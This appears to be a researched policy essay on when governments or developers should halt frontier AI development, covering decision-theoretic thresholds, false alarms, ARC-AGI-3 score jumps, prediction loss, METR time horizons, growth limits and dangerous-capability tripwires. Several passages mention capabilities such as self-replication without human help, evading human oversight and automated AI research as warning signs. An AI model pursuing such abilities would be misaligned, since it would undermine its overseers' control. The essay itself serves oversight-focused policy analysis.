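Suppose a government has to decide whether to halt work on a new model. If it halts a harmless model, people lose whatever the model would have done for them in the meantime. Call this cost *E*, for acting too early. If it lets a dangerous model go ahead, the harm costs *L*, for acting too late. When the probability of danger is *p*, halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is the better choice when

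*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

If halting too late would do fifty times as much harm as halting unnecessarily, the government should halt whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Near that limit, about 49 of every 50 halts would be unnecessary.

Weather forecasters use nearly the same rule. A farmer pays for frost covers whether or not the frost comes, so she compares the chance of frost with the cost of the covers divided by the value of the crop. If it costs $200 to protect a $10,000 crop, she should use the covers whenever the chance of frost is above 2%. She knows both prices, and after a few winters she also knows how far to trust the forecast, but a government deciding about AI has to guess how much precautions would cost, how much damage they would prevent, and how far to trust the warning.

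People disagree most about *L*. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is an expensive series of cyberattacks might put it at ten times *E*, and would wait for a 9% chance of danger before acting. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic might put it at 1,000 times *E* and act at 0.1%. If *L* includes human extinction and the loss of all future generations, it could be a million times *E*, and a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to act. No test could show that a model is that safe, so the rule would stop almost every model. Etzioni complains that fear of very unlikely disasters can justify almost any precaution, and his complaint applies to figures like this. Two people can therefore agree on a model's score, and even on the chance that it is dangerous, but disagree about whether to stop it.

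*E* is uncertain too. PauseAI accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that people might miss out on the benefits of AI if a pause came before the risks were large enough. If those benefits include treatments for fatal diseases, *E* consists partly of deaths and grows with every month of the pause.

The rule also assumes that halting prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *r* of the expected harm, perhaps because developers in other countries carry on, the limit becomes *E* / (*E* + *rL*). With *L* still at fifty times *E*, the limit is about 4% if a halt prevents half the harm and about 17% if it prevents a tenth. So someone who takes the danger very seriously could still oppose a halt at 10% because they doubt it would work.

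### What a high score tells us

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, the test flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 760 of the 1,900 safe ones. A high score therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 11% (95 of 855 flagged models), while a score below the threshold reduces it to about 0.4% (5 of 1,145 models).

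Even though this test catches nearly every dangerous model, eight out of nine flagged models are harmless. Whether to halt one anyway depends on *L*:

| *L* as a multiple of *E* | Halt above | Untested model (5%) | High score (11%) | Low score (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 10 | 9.1% | Continue | Halt | Continue |
| 50 | 2.0% | Halt | Halt | Continue |
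| 1,000 | 0.1% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The test affects the decision only for people who put *L* between 8 and 228 times *E*. Below that range, even a high score doesn't justify a halt, and above it, even a low score doesn't justify continuing.

People at different points in the range use the test in opposite ways. Someone who puts *L* at ten times *E* lets models go ahead until one gets a high score. At fifty times *E*, they would already halt an untested model, because 5% is above their 2% limit. A high score would only confirm that decision, while a low score would give them a reason to let the model proceed.

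This difference also appears in treaty proposals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast two views of who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do so. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed the treaty with a Moratorium Threshold, would make developers provide evidence of safety. If the chance of danger is 5%, Righetti's approach suits people who put *L* at less than 19 times *E*, and Miotti and Wasil's suits those who put it higher.

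Using the test can greatly reduce losses even though most of its flags are false. For the same 2,000 models, with *L* at fifty times *E*, the loss would be 100 × 50*E*, or 5,000*E*, if none were halted and 1,900*E* if all were. Halting only the flagged models would bring a loss of 1,010*E*, with 760*E* from the false alarms and 250*E* from the five misses.

That total is an average, and the actual loss could be far from it. In 2025, Stephenson derived formulas for both the expected loss and its variance for repeated predictions of a severe event. The variance matters for AI because a government will face only a few dozen leading models. It might raise many false alarms and never meet a dangerous model, or it might miss the first dangerous one.

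Flagging fewer safe models would do the most to make a high score more informative. If the test flagged 10% of safe models instead of 40%, the probability that a high-scoring model is dangerous would rise from 11.1% to 33%. Catching all dangerous models instead of 95% of them would raise it only to 11.6%. Regulators can flag fewer safe models by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more dangerous ones.

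Models that do well on one exam usually do well on others, so a second exam would partly repeat the first. If two exams were independent and equally good, a model that crossed both thresholds would have a 23% chance of being dangerous. With overlapping exams, the chance would be lower. A different kind of test, such as one for a specific dangerous ability, would add more information than a second exam, which is one argument for using exam scores as a first screen.

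Officials can also wait for better evidence before deciding. Suppose that a model has an 11% chance of being dangerous, and that a test due in three months will show whether it is. If it is dangerous, there is a one in ten chance that the harm will happen before then. Halting now has an expected loss of 0.89*E*, because there is an 89% chance that the model is harmless. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.011*L*, which is 0.56*E* if *L* is fifty times *E*. Waiting is better in that case, but halting immediately would be better if *L* were more than 80 times *E*.

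### How far ahead of the danger the threshold has to be

A threshold that identifies the right models is still useless if they cross it too late. The alarm has to come before the danger by at least

preparation time + interval between tests + decision time

Preparation time is how long it takes to put the safeguards in place. The full interval between tests counts because a model could reach the threshold the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. Decision time is how long officials need to check the result, argue about it and give an order. If preparation takes 12 months, tests are 3 months apart and a decision takes 2 months, the threshold has to be one that models reach 17 months before they become dangerous.

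Multiplying those months by the speed of progress converts them into points. On an index that rises 1.5 points a month, 17 months is 25.5 points, so the threshold should be about 25 points below the level at which the danger begins. If the index rises twice as fast, the threshold has to be 51 points below that level.

Regulators have to choose the threshold before they know how fast models will improve. Suppose they set it 25.5 points below the danger level and the rate of progress then doubles. Models would reach the danger level eight and a half months after crossing the threshold. Testing and deciding could take five of those months, leaving three and a half to put in place safeguards that take twelve.

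Faster progress is a realistic concern. Drawing on tests at the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If measuring them takes longer, tests could become less frequent just when faster progress requires more frequent testing.

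Such indexes already exist. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. If some danger began at 200 and the index rose 1.5 points a month, a regulator who needed 17 months' warning would set the threshold at 174.5, just above that record. But nobody knows what score marks any particular danger. If the real level were 185 instead of 200, the danger would arrive ten months earlier than the regulator expected.

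A percentage score on an exam can't go above 100%, so a regulator can't use it to set a threshold for a danger that begins well after models have learned to answer nearly every question.

Even below 100%, the gap between the scores at the threshold and at the danger level can be tiny. Suppose a danger begins at 5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, where GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. To give seventeen months' warning, the threshold would have to be 0.78 units lower, at 4.22. For the language test WinoGrande, their formula gives a score of 99.3% at the danger level and 98.6% at the threshold. A regulator would have to detect a difference of less than one percentage point, which faulty questions alone could hide.

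### How quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3

Scores can change a great deal in the three months between tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

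The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. If people need 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have expected models to take years to do well on the test.

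Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give a best score of 7.78% for July. The record then quadrupled, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and roughly doubled again in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These are the results on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write:

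| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

Someone who tested the leading models every March and September would have recorded 0.5% and then 62.7%. Testing at the end of every quarter would have added only a June score below 8%. The whole rise took eight months, so no threshold between 1% and 70% on this test could have given 17 months' notice of a 70% score.

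The scoring rule exaggerates the jump, since squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes low scores even lower. A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. But this doesn't explain most of the rise. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The early models mostly failed because they didn't understand the games.

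Scores also rose without any change in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the standard setup but 38.3% when OpenAI used two settings that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores, this raised Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%. A regulator who tests each model only at release would miss improvements like these, so it makes sense to retest existing models when people find better ways to use them.

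A dangerous ability may not improve as slowly as the best MMLU scores, which took two and a half years to go from 43.9% to 86.4%. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster, although their pace was unusual and the test doesn't measure a dangerous ability. Frequent testing is also cheap compared with the harm from sounding a warning too early or too late. Running GPT-6 Astra through the private ARC-AGI-3 games on the standard setup cost about $26,000.

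How often officials review the threshold matters for the same reason. Scholefield and colleagues found that Miotti and Wasil propose that countries meet at least once a year to review their thresholds, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Those proposals concern computation, but officials who met yearly, in March 2026, would have left any ARC-AGI-3 threshold unchanged throughout the rise in scores.

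### Whether to err early or late

Because nobody knows *p*, *L* or the speed of progress, a regulator has to decide which mistake to risk. PauseAI wants to err early. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the principle that someone facing an uncertain deadline should act as if the earliest possible deadline were the real one. For example, a student who can't find out whether an essay is due this Friday or next Friday should finish it by this Friday.

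That is good advice for an essay, because finishing a week early does little harm, but worse advice for a farmer who doesn't know when hail will come, since wheat harvested in May isn't ripe. The principle leaves out *E* and the probability that the shortest deadline is the real one. PauseAI also argues that the chance of catastrophe soon is already high enough to justify a pause, which applies the cost rule. Critics who reject the principle still have to explain why they think that chance is lower, or why a pause would do more harm or accomplish less than PauseAI expects.

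PauseAI's strongest practical point is that a treaty could take many years to come into effect. If it takes five, decision time rises from 2 months to 60, and the alarm has to come 75 months before the danger. On the index that rises 1.5 points a month, the threshold would have to be more than 112 points below the danger level. Probably few governments would start negotiating over models that far from being dangerous. PauseAI also expects opposition to grow as people invest more in AI and spend more on lobbying against a pause.

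Supporters of a conditional pause want governments or companies to make an if-then commitment now to stop if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, so that the years of bargaining come before the alarm. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would work partly like this. Developers above a computation threshold would face strict oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable.

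Supporters also expect a conditional pause to be more popular. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, but far fewer accept that anything better than GPT-4 is one. The more clearly the condition relates to harm people can see, the less opposition it is likely to provoke. Companies wouldn't have to give up anything they already do, and safety researchers could study more capable models before the pause began.

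A flat ban is easier to explain in a slogan than a conditional pause, and it gives developers fewer details to exploit. Its supporters also worry that a conditional pause might come too late. Defenders of the conditional pause reply that the condition can be cautious. For example, development could stop once a model completes ten tasks from a list that it would need to master before it could survive and copy itself without human help.

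A cautious condition brings back the original problem, though, because earlier signs look less like harm and make it harder to win support for acting. A condition that everyone finds alarming may leave very little time to act. In 2025 and 2026, developers' own assessments of dangerous abilities gave about one to three months' notice, far less than the 17 months in the example.

Whether a few months' warning is enough depends on the response. If tests are run weekly and the order to stop is agreed in advance, one month's notice could be enough to halt a training run, but safeguards that take a year to build need the longer warning. A separate threshold for each response therefore makes sense, with a lower score for slow, cheap preparations than for a halt.

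Stopping too early can also make the later danger worse. PauseAI discusses Nora Belrose's argument that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models when it ended. At the rate she cites, the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow by about 74% during a two-year pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. PauseAI answers that the pause should also cover relevant hardware improvements and last until people know how to build AI safely. A pause like that would reduce the sudden jump but raise *E*, because it would stop more useful work for longer. PauseAI also reports Nick Bostrom's worry that public concern could eventually go too far and make all AI development taboo.

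### How false alarms use up trust

The cost rule treats each decision separately, but a false alarm can make people ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, show how to include this in a forecaster's calculations. Let *c* be the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, *q* the share of people who follow a warning, and *P* the probability of bad weather above which the forecaster issues one. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average cost as a share of the loss is

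½ + *qc*(1 − *P*) − (*q*/2)(1 − *P*²)

The ½ is what people would lose on average without warnings. The next term is what those who follow the warnings spend on protection, and the last is the loss they avoid. If *q* stays the same whatever the forecaster does, the best *P* is equal to *c*. If protection costs 2% of the loss, the forecaster should warn at a 2% chance, even if many people ignore the warnings.

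The best value of *P* changes if false alarms reduce *q*. If the share of people who follow a warning equals the share of past warnings that proved correct, it rises from 2% to about 34%. A forecaster who kept warning at 2% would be wrong about half the time, so about half of people would ignore each warning.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI. Forecasters issue many warnings, while a government might issue only a few about AI. But a general exam could produce a larger share of false alarms than the forecaster does. In the earlier example, eight of nine flagged models were harmless. If a regulator had declared an emergency over each of the five or more models that passed PauseAI's 86% line before May 2025, it would have had trouble getting people to take another declaration seriously that month.

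The case for warning early is stronger when the possible harm is permanent. A regulator that stays quiet to protect its reputation benefits only if it can use that reputation later. If the first real danger is a catastrophe that nobody can undo, staying quiet is the worse mistake. The 34% figure reflects many repeated warnings, after which people recover from each loss and face the next storm.

A regulator can protect some of its credibility by announcing a probability instead of declaring that a model is dangerous. If it gives each of nine models a one-in-nine chance of being dangerous, and eight turn out to be harmless, its estimates were about right. It can also ask for less at first, because people are more likely to forgive a false alarm that led a company to run extra tests than one that shut the company down.

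## Fixed, relative and rate-of-change thresholds

A regulator who sets a threshold at the right distance from danger still has to decide whether to change it as AI improves. The threshold can stay fixed, rise with the best model, or fall every year as training gets more efficient. The regulator can also watch how fast models improve, whatever level they have reached.

### Thresholds that stay put

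A fixed exam-score threshold goes out of date when ordinary models pass it. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when it passed PauseAI's 86% threshold in March 2023. By 2025, gpt-oss, which anyone can download, scored about as high on a harder version of the exam. By then, a license requirement at 86% would have covered many models that few people worried about.

A fixed limit on computation can fail in the opposite way, as better training methods produce more capable models within the limit. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would already exceed it. But they expect that by the time such a treaty took effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could be much more capable than one trained with that amount today. They would therefore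 also restrict research into better training methods. This is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because research is harder for inspectors to detect than a data center.

### A percentage of the best score

During the 2023 debate on licensing, one critic of the 70% rule suggested an agency set the threshold every year as a percentage of the best model's performance. This would always cover the leading models and exempt most small developers.

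A relative threshold would also cover the leading models whether or not they were dangerous. On ARC-AGI-3, a threshold set at 90% of the best score would have been 0.45% in March 2026, when the best model could hardly play the games, and 71.1% in November. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 70.3%, would have avoided regulation in November only because Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher.

A model can drop out of the regulated group without changing. Suppose a model that can help someone make a pathogen scores 80 when the best score is 85, which puts the threshold at 76.5. A year later the best score is 95 and the threshold is 85.5, so anyone could release the old model without a license, even though it would help just as much with the pathogen. The critic's proposal partly deals with this by letting the agency list specific abilities that trigger regulation at any rank, which would again be fixed thresholds.

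A 2026 proposal would base the threshold on how long it would take to build a gravely dangerous system, rather than on how a model compares with the best one. It borrows from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Companies could keep an AI system only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need two to three years to build a gravely dangerous one. If someone leaked a better training method, the permitted level of capability would drop and companies might have to destroy their best models.

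This builds into the rule the lead time that a warning threshold is meant to provide. But regulators would still have to know what level of capability is dangerous and how fast a determined team could reach it. The proposal's author guessed that AI was only one to two years from fully automating its own development, so the permitted level would have to be below the best existing models. No government could enforce that limit on models whose parameters people have already downloaded.

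### Thresholds that fall every year

If training efficiency doubles every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today, a gain of 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousandfold. A limit that is just low enough now will then be about a thousand times too high. Commenters on the 2023 licensing plan therefore suggested lowering the limit on a schedule, for instance by half each year.

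The schedule depends on an uncertain estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to get the same result from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range). Over five years, it would fall by a factor of about 18 at the slow end and about 10,000 at the fast end. Halving the limit every year lowers it by a factor of 32 over the same period, which makes it a little stricter than necessary in the slow case and more than 300 times too high in the fast one.

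A falling limit also covers more people over time. If efficiency doubles every year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6,000 in ten years. Regulators would have to monitor university departments and hobbyists. One commenter in 2023 thought that any limit low enough to be safe would affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, and that supporters of the licensing plan should say so.

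### Prediction loss

A threshold on what a model can do doesn't need a schedule for efficiency, because better training methods show up in the measurement. The most basic measurement of this kind for a language model is its prediction loss, which reflects how well it predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). To calculate it, a tester takes a text of *N* tokens that the model hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

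loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is" and continues "Paris and". The model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then assigned "and" a probability of 0.2, since many other words could have followed. The two terms are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and their average is 0.92. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.5. The average uncertainty of the predictions was therefore the same as in a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

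Unlike exams, loss needs no answer key or human baseline, and models don't reach a perfect score that leaves no further improvement to measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should use loss as a shared basis for safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a private sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around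 0.68 to 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026, METR) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The acceleration matters mainly because a regulator who chose a threshold using the trend up to 2025 may now have far less lead time than planned. Pachocki also thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

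### Is the acceleration real?

gw (2026) gives a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the jump in similar terms. If that is right, the fast rate may not last, but the improvement has already happened, and regulators have lost time they could have used to prepare.

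The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. One concern is that recent models train more heavily on code, so they would do especially well on a sample of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of publicly downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The three results correlated strongly, which is some evidence against this concern.

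Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss broke from it. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

An earlier acceleration also showed up on some measures but not others. When models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024, progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The exception was a measure based on programming problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

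Combining data from different companies can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Someone who tracks only the world's best model sees two accelerations and may expect a third. Tracking each company separately shows one acceleration each, possibly because both adopted the same new training method at different times.

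### Why no loss value marks danger

The definition of loss doesn't connect 0.76 with mathematics or 0.70 with any other ability. OpenAI learned what its models could do at 0.76 by testing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast range of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify which abilities will appear at that loss or whether they will be dangerous.

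The loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If "Paris and" counted as one token, the model would give it a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the loss per token would be 1.83 instead of 0.92, although the prediction hadn't changed. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also have to use the same text for every company, since some text is easier to predict.

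A more serious problem is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it much more capable. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years, developers first reported that they couldn't rule out their models helping with biological weapons, and an alarm based on loss would probably not have gone off.

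Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would leave uncontrolled. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best downloadable models improved (13.3 points a year). If a danger lay 20 points above today's best model, models would reach it in about three years under a cap, instead of about a year and a half. The leading companies might improve faster than this under a cap, because they would put all their effort into the methods it didn't cover.

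Pachocki proposes limits based on loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Such a limit can be useful even if it doesn't mark the start of danger, because its purpose is to keep capabilities from getting too far ahead of safety work. But Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that developers would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then improve quickly once they were allowed to continue.

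### Halting at a set length of task

Task length is easier than loss to connect with danger. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts this at 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

One proposal is to halt development when this horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. That is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. A model with that horizon could by itself do much of the work of improving AI. The proposal describes two months as somewhat arbitrary, but its aim is to set a number that companies can't reinterpret later.

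The proposal was a response to OpenAI's safety framework, which contained a rate-of-change threshold. One way for a model to reach "Critical" in self-improvement was to make progress between model generations five times as fast for several months. If "several" means six, developers would make as much progress as they previously made in two and a half years before anyone could confirm that the model had reached the threshold. The framework also didn't explain how to measure a generation of progress.

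Two working months are about 330 hours, so a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes has to double about six times to reach that length. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and at that rate six doublings would take about three and a half years. *METR Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate of about three and a half months, which would shorten the total to about 21 months. Progress might also speed up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common argument that a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to handle tasks lasting several months.

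A long horizon on tests may still overstate what a model can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A halt rule would therefore have to specify the tasks and rule out extrapolation. However, measuring the horizon directly would be expensive. Having 100 people each do one two-month task for comparison would take almost 17 person-years of work.

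### Legal limits on growth

In late 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

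A growth limit could slow progress considerably. If companies were allowed to double their models' time horizon only once a year, going from about five hours to two working months would take six years instead of 21 months.

CAISI would first have to choose a unit for measuring progress, and the choice can make steady progress look fast or slow. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a model that starts at 0 and improves by one unit a year would get predicted scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on WinoGrande. Its yearly gain in test score would fall from 23 points to 7. A limit of ten points a year would block the first two steps but allow the third, even though it brings the model to its highest capability.

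A growth limit can also restrict the wrong company. Moonshot's score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled in three months, partly because it started far behind. A company already at 95% could gain only five points, well within most limits, even if its model were more dangerous. To avoid this, CAISI could apply the limit only above a certain level of capability, but then it would need a fixed threshold as well.

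The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Over those 18 months, time horizons would grow about 35-fold if they kept doubling every three and a half months. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss would fall by another 0.23, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing breakthroughs in mathematics.

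## Testing for dangerous capabilities directly

Regulators who rely on exam scores, prediction loss or time horizons have to guess at what level a model becomes dangerous. The main alternative is to test each new model directly for a dangerous ability and tie the result to an if-then commitment. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company won't release it until it has made sure that consumers can't easily get that help.

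By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed commitments like this, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar. But none of the published frameworks explained how the company had chosen its list of dangerous abilities. Karnofsky tried to give reasons for these choices. He isn't neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he discloses.

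### Karnofsky's tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky would set a tripwire only for an ability that could plausibly cause very large harm, beyond the risks society already faces. He looks for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost trillions. The damage also has to stay high after people respond to early incidents. A model that was good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defenses after the first cases, perhaps using the same AI.

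The safeguards also have to be hard to build. A developer could apply a quick, inexpensive fix as soon as the danger seemed possible. An advance commitment is more useful when the safeguard needs long preparation or new research, as do reliably stopping users from tricking a model into helping them and keeping a foreign government from stealing its parameters.

In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, where the cost includes the benefits people lose through delay. Suppose a model adds a 2% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Safeguards that halve that chance are worth having if they cost less than $1 billion. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates of the damage from each threat, but he calls the result a sketch and says further analysis could remove items from his list or add others.

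Two of his six candidates are the abilities to help a nonexpert make and release a chemical or biological weapon and to help state programs develop far more harmful ones. Two more involve hacking. One is the ability to raise a middling state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, and the other is the ability to greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The last two are the abilities to make professional persuasion much cheaper and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. He thinks the case for the two hacking abilities is probably weaker than for some of the others, partly because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws.

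Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could practically run within a year or so. The test for biological weapons uses a harmless task of similar difficulty, since nobody should ask novices to make a real weapon. For hacking, experts could use the model to attack consenting organizations and then report how they got in. For persuasion, campaigners could measure the cost of changing a vote using AI and compare it with the known cost of doing so through television ads and canvassing.

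Limit evals are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky doesn't expect developers to run them on every model. They mainly guide the design of cheaper tests. If passing a limit eval requires some simpler skill, a developer can test for that skill and skip the limit eval for any model that lacks it.

A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, where conditions are less convenient than in a test. But the developer would have no harder practical test to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume the model may well have the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

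### Questions and simulated tasks

The direct tests that are easiest to run are written questions on hazardous subjects. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical virology problems and includes images. Once experts have set a baseline, it needs no volunteers, so a developer can run it on every version of a model. Anthropic reports that experts average 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview scores 57.4%.

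A very low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer virology questions can't give much useful advice on the subject. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could help a novice, because the questions use technical terms that a novice wouldn't know, and a novice may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next.

Still, these questions test for dangerous capabilities more directly than ordinary benchmarks do. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, with the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice asks developers to assess. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things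 up. An AI model classified the questions, after the researchers had checked its judgment against people's. The study measured only what the questions cover, and benchmark scores can rise along with abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover, as Ren and colleagues found for hazardous knowledge.

Simulated tasks are more demanding because the model has to plan, use software tools and work through many steps. Anthropic gives models two long virology tasks and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. On the harder task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, so a difference of 0.02 put them on opposite sides of the threshold. On the easier task, both were well above it, at 0.94 and 0.91.

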